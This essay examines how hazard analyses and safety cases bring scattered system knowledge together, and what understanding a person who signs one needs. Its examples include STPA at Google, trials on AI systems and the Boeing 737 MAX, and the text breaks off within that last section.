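# Hazard analyses and safety cases as carriers of system understanding, and the responsibility of those who sign them

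## What the documents are and what responsibility is said to require

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, and the written record of that search. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers produce both for nuclear reactors, aircraft, railways, oil platforms and medical software, and developers of the most capable AI models have also used safety cases since 2024.

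No single engineer understands the whole of a reactor, an airliner or a large AI system. One person knows the pumps, another the control software, and another what operators actually do on a night shift. A manager who knows each of these less well than the specialists do has to decide whether the system may run. Hazard analyses and safety cases bring the scattered knowledge together so that the manager can decide, usually by signing a document. It is far from obvious that this works, because the document may be only a collection of separate reports, and the person who signs it may still understand very little about the system.

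### Searching for hazards

Hazard analysis often begins with a team asking what could go wrong with each part of a design. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, the team takes one pipe or signal at a time and asks what would follow from too much flow, too little, none, or reverse flow. Analysts then examine the team's findings using other methods. In a fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, they list the ways a component can fail and trace the effects of each failure. A risk table combines the likelihood of each harm with its severity.

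In *Safety Case Development*, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid review these techniques and conclude that none is powerful enough to use alone. The results of one feed into another, so a failure found in the component analysis should also appear in the fault tree. Drawing on experience in aerospace, cars, nuclear power and rail, they report that engineers often managed these links ad hoc, and that the analyses in real safety cases contradicted one another in surprising ways. Even if each analysis is sound on its own terms, together they may not describe a single system. A newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the interactions and models a system as controllers, control actions and feedback.

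### From hazards to an argument

A safety case is the argument, based on what the hazard analysts found, that a system is safe enough to use. A list of hazards alone cannot establish this. *Safety cases* (June 2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guide that British nuclear inspectors use to judge such cases, describes their parts. A claim is an assertion that the writers must show to be true with suitable confidence. ONR's example is that nuclear fuel will stay intact, and so contain the fission products, both in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. Evidence is the facts behind a claim, such as calculations, test results and operating experience. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Writers should also state the context, meaning the system, use and surroundings they have in mind, and their assumptions, meaning what they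 accept as true without showing it.

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a notation that shows these parts in a diagram so a reader can see which evidence supports which claim and why. ONR lets writers use any notation or none.

Wilson and colleagues give an example small enough to draw in words. A system has two "lanes", parallel channels that do the same job. Put it in a car with electronic brakes:

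- Claim: the car will lose its brakes rarely enough to meet the safety requirement.
- Context: a passenger car on public roads.
- Argument: either lane can brake the car alone, so the brakes go only when both lanes fail, and if the lanes fail independently that will almost never happen.
- Evidence: calculations of how often the hardware in each lane fails, and a common-mode failure analysis, which is a search for single causes that could disable both lanes together.
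- Assumption: garages service the car at the intervals that the calculations take for granted.

Invented figures can show how much the risk estimate depends on the lanes failing independently. Suppose each lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour of driving. If the failures are independent, the chance that both lanes fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. But if one in every hundred lane failures comes from a power supply that feeds both lanes, the chance of losing both is roughly 1/100 × 1/10,000, or 1 in a million. That is a hundred times higher, although the figures for the separate lanes are still correct. Safety engineers call the shared supply a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the case. A specialist in the lane hardware might have no cause to notice it, but someone who knows the wiring can identify it once they learn that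 the argument depends on independence.

This is why the argument matters as a separate part of the safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to a published AI safety case template that goes directly from evidence to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting them. For the brakes, that would mean citing the failure rates in support of the claim without mentioning independence.

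A safety case can contain a good argument that is hard to find. Wilson and colleagues found that the volume of detailed analysis in large cases threatened the clarity of the overall argument. When they studied industrial cases, they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to extract the argument, which was often convincing.

### Where safety cases came from

In 1957 a plutonium production reactor at Windscale, in the north of England, caught fire. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. Feakins and colleagues write that the safety case was formally introduced to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

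Offshore oil followed after a much deadlier accident, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea that killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990 with 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each of their installations, and regulations requiring this came in 1992. Under this kind of regime, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that it has met it, whereas an older style of regulation gave the operator a list of rules to follow. Part of the hope was that operators would learn from writing the argument. ONR's guide quotes the view, from Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that such regimes should "encourage people to think as actively as they can to reduce risks".

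AI developers took the idea of safety cases from nuclear power, aviation and similar fields. Two research papers that proposed them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, cited the record in those fields as a reason to adopt them. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included them in their safety frameworks.

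Feakins and colleagues criticize how AI work has borrowed the safety case. In established practice, they argue, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system, so that the search for hazards can change what they build. Much of the AI work uses the case only at the end, to judge whether a finished model is safe to release. They give the contrasting example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because tests failed to produce a crash. A case started too late risks becoming what the field calls paper safety: documents that satisfy a requirement but have little effect on what anyone knows or does.

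The criticism is fair about what a safety case ought to be, but its contrast between AI and other industries probably overstates how well the others do. Wilson and colleagues made much the same complaint about traditional industries, where engineers often treated the safety case as a presentation task once the system existed, and so left out the judgement and experience that had gone into building it.

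### The tracing condition

A safety case leads to a decision that somebody has to answer for. The debate about autonomous weapons produced one fairly exact answer to the philosophical question of what that person must understand. Many states and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that select their own targets, but there was no detailed account of what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) aimed to provide one that designers could use, including designers of civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

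They propose two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system's behaviour should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. The second, tracing, concerns what those people understand, and is the condition relevant to signing.

The idea of tracing is familiar from ordinary life. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of the crash and still be responsible for it, because responsibility traces back to an earlier decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person at two moments to many people and the machines they build. Their tracing condition holds that at least one human being among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, both of the following:

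- what the system is capable of, and what effects its use may have in the world;
- that other people may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and the role they occupy.

One person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody does. The programmers of a weapon are vividly aware of its limits but do not feel responsible for its use, since they expect the commanders to make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training or experience. The organisation has both the knowledge and the acceptance of responsibility that the condition requires, but in different people, so there is still a gap in responsibility. The same gap could arise in any large project where some people build the system and others approve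 it.

On a generous reading of "in a position to understand", a director who has the full safety case and two free weeks to read it is in a position to understand the system, and almost any competent signer would pass. The two philosophers' later remarks about commanders point to a stricter reading. They list what a general would have to weigh before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that setting, how open its software is to tampering, and whether staff could shut it down at once. They then warn against assuming that commanders can assess all this merely because official procedures require it. Commanders need a sound understanding of what the weapon can and cannot do. The purpose is partly preventive, since a person who understands the system and feels answerable for it can act before anything goes wrong.

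The condition allows people to rely on others. A pilot should check the aircraft before flying or have others inspect it, which means depending on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the pilot has done what a pilot should and the aircraft fails because someone else was negligent, that person may be responsible. Philosophers have tried to say when such reliance becomes warranted deference, and how far a signer may depend on it is one of the harder problems discussed below.

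Moral responsibility is also distinct from legal liability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of liability require only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm. On a British nuclear site, the organisation keeps the legal duty to produce an adequate safety case, whichever employee owns the document. A signature can therefore help to establish who is legally liable even if nobody understood the system.

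### Taking someone's word and understanding why

In *Replies* (Elgin, 2020), a set of answers to critics, the philosopher Catherine Elgin discusses a physician who hears from an intern that test results show a patient has pancreatic cancer. The physician trusts the intern and goes to tell the patient without looking at the results. If the intern is reliable, the physician may well know that the patient has cancer, but telling the patient on that basis still seems irresponsible. The patient will have questions about this particular cancer and what would happen under different treatments, and can reasonably expect the physician to be able to answer them. A director who signs because a trusted team has concluded that the system is acceptably safe is in much the same position, and may know that the system is safe but have no idea why.

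Elgin defines understanding in *True Enough* (2017), and Bloomfield (2026), who wants to make understanding an explicit part of safety engineering, quotes the definition in *Understanding*. Someone who understands a topic is committed to "a comprehensive, systematically linked body of information" about it. The information has to be based on fact and answer to reasons or evidence, and it must let the person draw conclusions that are not trivial, argue about the topic and perhaps act on it. This commitment does not require belief, but it does require being willing and able to use the information in reasoning and acting. A model can therefore contribute to understanding without being strictly true. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin (2018) recommends idealised models even to an omniscient God. This offers safety engineers some reassurance, because every hazard analysis simplifies.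 A simplification does harm when it omits something the decision depends on, such as the power supply in a model of the brakes.

Elgin explains the metaphor of "grasping" a subject as an ability, which includes "knowing how to exploit the information or insight one's understanding provides". In one example, which Elgin takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a student uses an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, to show why some planets seem at times to move backwards across the sky. The student can also show what would change if Mercury were a little further from the sun. Elgin sees no reason to deny that this student understands the motion of the planets, even if the student cannot put it into words. A person can display a grasp of something by explaining it or by getting it right when the circumstances change. Someone who grasps the argument about the brakes can say what would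 happen if a mechanic ran both lanes off one supply.

Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, tests the idea of commitment with the case of Stella, a creationist who teaches evolutionary theory expertly but believes none of it. Gordon does not find it obvious that Stella fails to understand evolution. Elgin replies that Stella understands the theory, as a literary scholar understands *Paradise Lost*, but not how the diversity of life came about. Elgin's distinction applies to safety documents, whoever is right about Stella. A reviewer can master a safety case as a text, checking every reference and finding the weak points in its logic, and still not understand the plant.

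*Explicating objectual understanding* treats understanding as a matter of degree that depends partly on how well a person can use a theory. A signer therefore need not understand the system as well as the specialists do, and how much understanding is enough will vary with the decision. Signers' own impressions are poor evidence that they understand enough. Bloomfield points to what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, a bias in which people think they understand a complex system in detail until somebody asks them to explain it step by step.

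### Two separate questions

Elgin notes that the understanding evolutionary theory provides is available in books, journals and websites, but that this doesn't show whether any particular person has it. To understand the diversity of life through the theory, a person has to be able to use it. Likewise, a safety case can contain an understanding of a system that its readers are unable to use.

The integration question is whether a competent reader could get from a document an understanding of the system that none of its contributors could have supplied alone. This means understanding how the parts and their setting act together, as well as knowing each part.

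The question is whether reviewing and signing a hazard analysis or safety case gives a person the understanding that responsibility requires. The tracing condition sets the standard for that understanding, and Elgin's notion of grasp offers a way to tell whether someone meets it.

The answers can differ. In the brake example, the hardware specialist and the wiring specialist could work through the common-mode analysis together and discover the shared power supply, which neither had recognised as a danger. The company would then fit a separate supply for each lane, and the safety case would record the discovery, the change and the reason for it. This would be a success on the integration question. But a director could then read the summary, see that the lanes are independent, and sign. If a parts shortage six months later led the factory to propose running both lanes off one supply for a few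 weeks, the director could see two working lanes in every car and agree, without understanding the reason for separate supplies that the safety case records.

A signer can also understand a system well when its safety case is poor. Wilson and colleagues observe that "it is often people who hold safety cases together": a few key individuals know the system and its safety in depth, but their assumptions and reasons are never written down. If one of them signs, the next signer still has only the poor document to work from.

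When examining a real case, it therefore helps to ask whose knowledge went into the document, since an analysis can only combine what people brought to it. It also helps to ask what knowledge was missing, and whether nobody had it or a nearby engineer could have supplied it. It matters who signed, and whether that person saw the decision as their own, as the commanders in the weapons example did and the programmers did not. The hardest thing to find out is what the signer could have explained about the system, or predicted about it if something changed, since organisations keep the signatures but seldom any record of that understanding.

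## System-theoretic hazard analysis at Google and in trials on AI systems

In the brake example, a part had to fail before anyone came to harm, but some accidents happen while every part does what its designers intended. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes an Airbus A320 that landed and could not use its thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow an aircraft on the ground. Reversers are dangerous in flight, so the software blocked them until it had evidence of a landing: a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut, and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. This unusual landing did not meet those conditions at first, and the software prevented the pilots from overriding it. The software deployed the reversers nine seconds after touchdown, and the aircraft overran the runway, crashed and caught fire.

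Pilots know that an aircraft can land on one wheel before the other in a crosswind, and the software engineers knew the thresholds they had set. Someone had to combine this knowledge to see the danger.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who had worked in safety engineering for 40 years when she wrote *Safety III* (2020), treats accidents like this as problems of control. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who run it, so engineers cannot secure it just by making each component reliable. Fault trees and failure mode analyses mostly start from things that break. An analyst could add the A320's landing logic to a fault tree, but would have to think of it first, with little help from the procedure. In STPA, which Leveson developed, analysts examine the commands and information that pass between the system's parts.

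### The quota rightsizer

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to Klein (2025), an engineer there. One of the company's analyses is public in enough detail to follow step by step, in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* by Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss. USENIX, an association for computing professionals, published the article in December 2024. SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping Google's services running.

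Google sets quotas of computing resources for some of its internal software. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, a program called the quota rightsizer cuts the quota automatically, so the capacity does not sit idle.

In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts name the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, and the hazards. The loss here is an outage of an important service. A hazard, in Leveson's sense, is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For example, a service whose quota is too small for a busy day might run for weeks without trouble, and engineers could notice and correct the problem in that time.

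The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of which people, teams and programs control what. Downward arrows show the commands each controller can give, and upward arrows show the information it gets back. For example, the rightsizer sends quota cuts down to the quota system and gets back the service's current usage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss suggest checking the diagram against cybernetics pioneer W. R. Ashby's four conditions for control. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the thing it controls, and a way to observe that thing's state.

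In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask when it could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give a command that the system needs, give a wrong one, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. For example, cutting a quota below what the service needs is an unsafe control action by the rightsizer, so the analysts write a safety requirement that the rightsizer must never do this.

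The analysts finish by working out how the unsafe action could come about. They write loss scenarios, which for the rightsizer fall into four groups:

- The rightsizer itself behaves incorrectly.
- The rightsizer works correctly, but from wrong or missing information.
- The rightsizer sends a command that never reaches the quota system.
- The quota system receives the command and behaves incorrectly.

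A scenario in which the rightsizer receives a wrong usage figure quickly stood out. That figure came from several data collectors and some tricky logic for combining their results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service is using 800 units of a 1,000-unit quota, and one collector stops reporting, so the total comes out at 300. The rightsizer would cut the quota to about 300, as designed, and the service would lose more than half of what it was using. Google's engineers had paid a lot of attention to the algorithm that calculates the cut, but they understood the path that supplied the usage figure much less well.

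In 2021, the rightsizer received an incorrect usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. Google's engineers had foreseen that a cut might be wrong, and the system held this one for several weeks so that someone could step in. But it didn't notify anyone that a cut was pending. In Ashby's terms, the people who could have stopped it had a goal and a way to act, but no way to observe. When the hold ended, the cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

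Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not say whether the engineers analysed the rightsizer before or after this outage, but they write that nobody was looking for the hazard at the time, which suggests that the analysis came afterwards. If so, the engineers had a known accident to guide them, and the example is better evidence of how STPA works than of how well it predicts. Falzone and Treynor Sloss also write that engineers have used STPA to anticipate similar problems in many other Google systems.

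The example also shows where analysts would bring together knowledge from different teams. The article does not describe the teams, but in a company of Google's size different people probably wrote the adjustment algorithm, maintained the data collectors and ran the critical service. Each could have described their own part correctly. Analysts first combine this knowledge when they draw the control structure, because they have to ask what each component sends and receives. The diagram alone would show only that a usage figure goes to the rightsizer. The analysts would discover the problem when they worked through the loss scenarios and asked what would happen if that figure were too low. To answer, they would need someone who knows how the figure could go wrong and someone who knows what the algorithm would do with it. The repairs also spanned these areas of work, since Google had to redesign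 parts of its software that had previously seemed unrelated.

A competent engineer can learn something from the finished scenario even if none of those people knew it. The answer to the integration question is therefore yes for one danger in one system.

### The Google pilot and later results

Falzone and John Thomas had earlier described a pilot in *STPA at Google* (2021). Thomas, the MIT researcher behind the A320 example, also wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. Mylius (2025) reports the pilot's main result in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the system they studied. Had they done the analysis at the outset, it "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

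This is good evidence that STPA can be cost-effective. Two part-time engineers cost Google far less than a major outage would, and they found real defects that had passed the company's ordinary reviews.

The figure of four incidents is weaker evidence because it is a judgement about something that did not happen. It is right only if analysts who did not yet know about the incidents would have written down the same scenarios, someone would have picked those scenarios from the list and fixed them, and the fixes would have worked. People who know how events turned out usually overestimate how obvious the warning signs were. The estimate also lacks a comparison, so the pilot cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of giving good engineers time to look. Two equally able engineers might have found many of the same defects in five months with fault trees, or by reading the designs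 and talking to the teams.

Google's later reports are mostly about scale. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that an analysis takes engineer-weeks, and that engineers have found hundreds of scenarios and dealt with them before they caused outages, some with quick patches and some with planned redesigns. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus) mentions that Barroso has spent five years applying STPA and a companion method for investigating accidents to dozens of critical internal systems. *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025) credits design-stage analysis on Google Maps with preventing major incidents and saving months of rework.

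Google would probably not have kept this up for five years if its engineers had found it useless. But these reports come from people who teach or promote the method inside the company, and a count of scenarios is weak evidence of how many would have led to an outage. Comparing outage rates between analysed systems and similar unanalysed ones would be much more convincing. Google's engineers also explain in the company's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that they are adapting "pure" STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. Some of the credit may therefore belong to Google's version of the method, and to engineers who were already very good.

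Good engineers are not enough to make STPA succeed, however. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes a multi-year, government-funded effort to apply STPA to an information system where mistakes would have serious consequences. The presenters call the engineers highly educated, experienced and talented, but the project was not producing the expected results. Auditors eventually compared the work with J3307, an industry standard that sets out the steps of an STPA and what each should deliver, to help decide whether to proceed, change course or pause. The audit happened partly by luck and partly because an influential insider knew the method. Without that person, the project might have continued to produce documents for years. Organisations have little reason to publicise failed analyses, so the published record probably makes STPA look more dependable than it is.

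### Comparisons with older methods

A fairer test would require several groups of similar people to analyse the same system with different methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) did this with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They knew of no earlier experiment that had compared STPA with both fault trees and failure mode analysis.

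They divided the students at random into three groups of seven and trained every group in all three methods. The groups analysed the control software of a train door, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, so that no method had the advantage of the ablest group or the easiest system. Each group had two hours per analysis. At the end, its members compared their individual findings and agreed on a list of software safety requirements, meaning what the software must or must not do for the system to be safe.

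Students using STPA listed on average 44% of all the requirements reported for a system, compared with 33% using failure mode analysis and 23% using fault trees. They also identified more types of requirement with STPA. It took longer, averaging 116 minutes, compared with 94 for failure mode analysis and 88 for fault trees. These differences were statistically significant, except for the difference in time between the two older methods.

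Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated what they call "recall" by dividing each method's count by the total from all three methods, so the three shares add up to 100%. Recall normally means the share of everything there is to find. Their figures show which method produced the longest list, but not how many dangers all three methods missed or whether the extra requirements mattered. Each average comes from only three analyses, one for each system. But the students using STPA nearly ran out of time, so a longer session might have widened the gap. The result is mild evidence that STPA prompts beginners to think of more requirements.

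The experiment provides little if any evidence about understanding. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found no significant difference in "understandability", but their questionnaire asked only whether students found each method's procedure and notation clear. Nobody tested what the students understood about the train door or the brakes after the analysis. The experiment was also poorly suited to studying integration, because every student in a group received the same documents and there was little scattered knowledge to bring together.

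A project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) came closer to working conditions. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report that about 20 FAA specialists took part, along with experts from the European and Brazilian regulators, the UN's civil aviation agency and NASA. The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already taken through the standard safety assessments. They did not see which problems had emerged in service until after their analysis. Using STPA, they found real flaws in design, requirements, human interactions and operations that the earlier teams had overlooked.

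Hindsight affects this result much less than it affects the Google estimate, because the participants did not know about the later problems. Some of the result may still come from taking a fresh look at finished designs, since no parallel group re-examined the same designs with the older methods. Much of the rest of the evaluation is survey data. Every participant who answered thought STPA was a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about automation and human factors. This is encouraging, but they had just spent time learning the method, partly from its proponents. Thomas wrote up both this project and the Google pilot, so the two most favourable results are less independent than they look.

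Thomas and Van Houdt say a team should include people from all the relevant disciplines and a facilitator, who typically needs years of experience leading large STPA projects. They warn that success is limited when a team lacks training, practice or a qualified facilitator. This is consistent with the failed government project, where talented engineers did not get the expected results.

### Trials on AI systems

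An airline, its regulator and its passengers agree that a crash is a loss. People agree much less about what counts as harm from an AI system, and the system may also change after release. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems to see how much of it would carry over. They chose systems that differ in kind:

- a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that predicts sepsis in pre-term infants so that clinicians can begin tests early;
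- a reinforcement learning algorithm, under development in Canada, that learns to adjust the insulin dose for each patient with an artificial pancreas;
- text-to-image models that artists use to make storyboards for videos.

Rismani learned about each system from people who knew it. For the sepsis model, the sources were a preliminary meeting with the developer and a data scientist, and a published paper. For the insulin system, they were monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months, and for the image models, eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Rismani, who was not a member of any of the teams, then used this knowledge to carry out the analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts.

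The three researchers kept the four steps, with changes that they collected into a guideline called PHASE. They widened the losses beyond injury and damage to include, for example, a diabetic patient's loss of comfort and autonomy or an artist's loss of creativity. They also drew the boundary of each system around the work of developing and using a model. Developers can choose the data and the design but have much less control over what the model learns from them, so a boundary around the model alone would leave out most of the points where someone could intervene.

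The control structure had to allow for roles that change. The sepsis model nominally only advises physicians, but if the hospital requires them to use it, the model constrains what they do and belongs on the diagram as a controller. The search for unsafe control actions needed little change, although whether an action was unsafe often depended more on the social setting than on technical timing. Rismani and colleagues added a class of loss scenarios in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what a model can do faster than the organisation changes its safeguards.

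Their most useful finding for the integration question is that developers often train a model on data that another group collected and processed at a different time, and have no regular way to tell that group what they learn about the data. Google's engineers had a similar blind spot about their usage figure. A control structure helps because a missing feedback arrow is fairly easy to notice once somebody has drawn the others.

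Rismani and colleagues also claim that their approach creates "traceable accountability chains between harms and those who can mitigate the harm". Their sepsis analysis contains the links for such a chain. An infant could die because the model performs badly, which could happen because the team that processed the data chose the wrong clinical variables. That team could therefore prevent the harm.

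This is useful for the signature question, but the tracing condition requires more. The chain identifies people who could act, but it does not show that they understand what their choice of variables might do to an infant, or accept that others could rightly hold them responsible for it. The programmers and commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's weapons example would both appear on a well-drawn control structure, but the gap between them would remain. Still, once a hospital knows which team made the choice, it can ask that team what it understood.

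In their published safety frameworks, frontier AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting as ways to identify hazards, but they do not describe a systematic method. Mylius applied all four steps of STPA to the scenario in a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside an AI company. The analysis identified causes that the sketch had not made explicit, many of them outside the technology. For instance, commercial pressure could delay a safety decision, or staff could lack the authority to enforce one. The company could also rely on an untested assumption about how people would behave, or have no way to confirm that a safeguard had worked. Some scenarios required both a technical and a human weakness, so a specialist in either might have seen only half of the problem.

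The comparison is less one-sided than it may seem because, as Mylius acknowledges, the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive and another systematic method might have led to similar findings. Mylius also worked from a published description, and recommends trying the method on a real system with information from its developers. The study shows that the method can be applied to a frontier AI system and will raise organisational questions that technical staff might pass over. How much danger it would uncover at an actual company is still unknown.

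Mylius also suggests building the safety case directly from the analysis. The top claim is that the system is safe to deploy in a certain context. The claims below it are that the developers have prevented each loss, then each hazard, and so on down through the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios to evidence for particular safeguards. Leveson might not welcome this use of her method. According to *All we can do is find problems* (2020), she told a workshop that anyone using hazard analysis to prove a system safe is using it wrong. Building the case this way is useful because people can follow the links when something changes. In the brake example, a director about to approve a single power supply for both lanes could have followed a link from the supply to the claim that the lanes fail independently.

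### What the diagram leaves out, and who learns from it

Klein's description of the output of STPA as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss" is too strong, because the control structure that analysts work from is a simplification. They can be thorough about everything on it and still ask no questions about a controller that nobody has drawn. If a second program at Google also changed quotas, and no one in the room knew about it, every scenario on the list could be correct and the list would still miss a conflict between the two programs.

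Leaving things out also makes the diagram useful. One participant in the FAA project found it difficult, perhaps impossible, to describe how a subsystem behaves without a detailed block diagram, but thought it essential to declutter that diagram to show the interactions. In the rightsizer diagram, a single arrow stood for several data collectors and a complicated calculation. This drastic simplification did no harm because the procedure led the engineers to ask what would happen if the information on that arrow were wrong, and to answer that they had to examine the collectors and the calculation.

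Judging what to leave out of a system diagram takes skill. Garrett Holthaus, who teaches STPA at Google, writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that the right level of abstraction is one of the harder things to teach. Analysts can reduce the risk of omitting something important by drawing the system at several levels of detail and correcting the diagram after incidents, but they will rarely know that they have included everything that matters. *STPA for program management* (2025) presents a modest analysis of a programme for curating generative-AI training materials. It describes the results as accurate but not exhaustive, which makes them more believable.

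The other objection is that people learn far more from carrying out an analysis than from reading one. The evidence mostly supports this. Holthaus reports that building the model changes how engineers think about a design. Thomas and Van Houdt find that the best teams consist of experts who can become comfortable with discovering gaps in their own knowledge. Experts discover these gaps when a colleague asks a question they can't answer, but a later reader sees only the answer the team settled on.

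*Conscription devices, boundary objects, and GDocs*, a blog post about engineering drawings, gives an example from metalwork. A designer sees a welded joint on a drawing as part of a support structure, while the people in the workshop see it as labour. If the designer talks to the welders and they suggest a shape that needs fewer welds, the new drawing contains a small part of what the welders know. But someone who picks up the drawing a year later sees only the shape and may not know that the welders influenced it. A control structure has the same weakness unless the people who draw it also write down why each arrow is there.

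Mylius is more optimistic about readers, arguing that control structure diagrams can look confusing at first but should help people who must make decisions about an unfamiliar system to understand it quickly, especially in an emergency. The FAA participants also thought they could produce results that would be easier for engineers, pilots and flight testers outside the safety team to review. Both ideas are plausible, but neither study tested what people could explain or predict after being given a diagram they had not helped to make.

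Readers should easily learn some of what an analysis teaches. Anyone at Google can read and remember that too low a usage figure will lead the rightsizer to starve a healthy service of resources. A reader would find it harder to work out what would happen if the company shortened the waiting period or replaced one of the data collectors. The engineers who spent weeks on the analysis could probably answer at once. By Elgin's standard, they grasp the system, while the reader may only have learned a fact about it. The case for answering yes to the integration question is therefore strongest for the team that does the analysis, and good for the particular dangers that the team writes down. That readers will also gain a wider understanding of the system is still mostly a hope.

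This affects how far an organisation should automate the work. Mylius points out that a systematic method breaks the analysis into small, well-defined tasks, so language models could do more of it and human experts less. That might well produce longer and more thorough lists. But if people come to understand a system by arguing over its control structure, an organisation that leaves this to models will have fewer people who understand the system, even though the document is better. It would probably do better to give the models the repetitive work, such as checking every command against the four ways it could be unsafe, and have its own experts draw the diagram and judge the scenarios.

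The analysis of the training programme also suggests that taking part in an analysis could help signers. The team consisted of two facilitators and the programme's owner. They met for about an hour a week over four months, and the whole analysis took about 50 hours. Because the owner had helped to work out who controlled what and where feedback was missing, they did not have to recover an understanding of the programme from a finished report. The director of a nuclear site could not follow every analysis so closely, but could attend the sessions where the teams draw the top-level control structure, and would hear which questions the specialists found hard to answer.

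## The Boeing 737 MAX: separate safety assessments that were never joined

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading, and software that relied on it repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control.

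Boeing had assessed what would happen if this software acted when it should not. It had also assessed false readings from the sensor, and it had a figure for how quickly pilots react. The FAA had certified the aircraft. Three American documents best explain why this work produced no warning. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, took part in both investigations and published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff with access to internal Boeing emails, is the harshest of the three.

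### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), this placement tended to push the nose up further. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the angle still appeared too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS acted again.

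The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one false reading could set it off.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where the force on the control column did not build up as smoothly as the rules require. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to cover this too. A stabiliser has less effect at low speed and has to move further, so the most that MCAS could move it in one activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, in a covering letter, describes a "relatively benign system" that became "a much more aggressive system".

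### The four-second assumption

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the ways each aircraft function could fail and rate the effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how rare the failure has to be and how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload. According to the NTSB, this rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it immediately.

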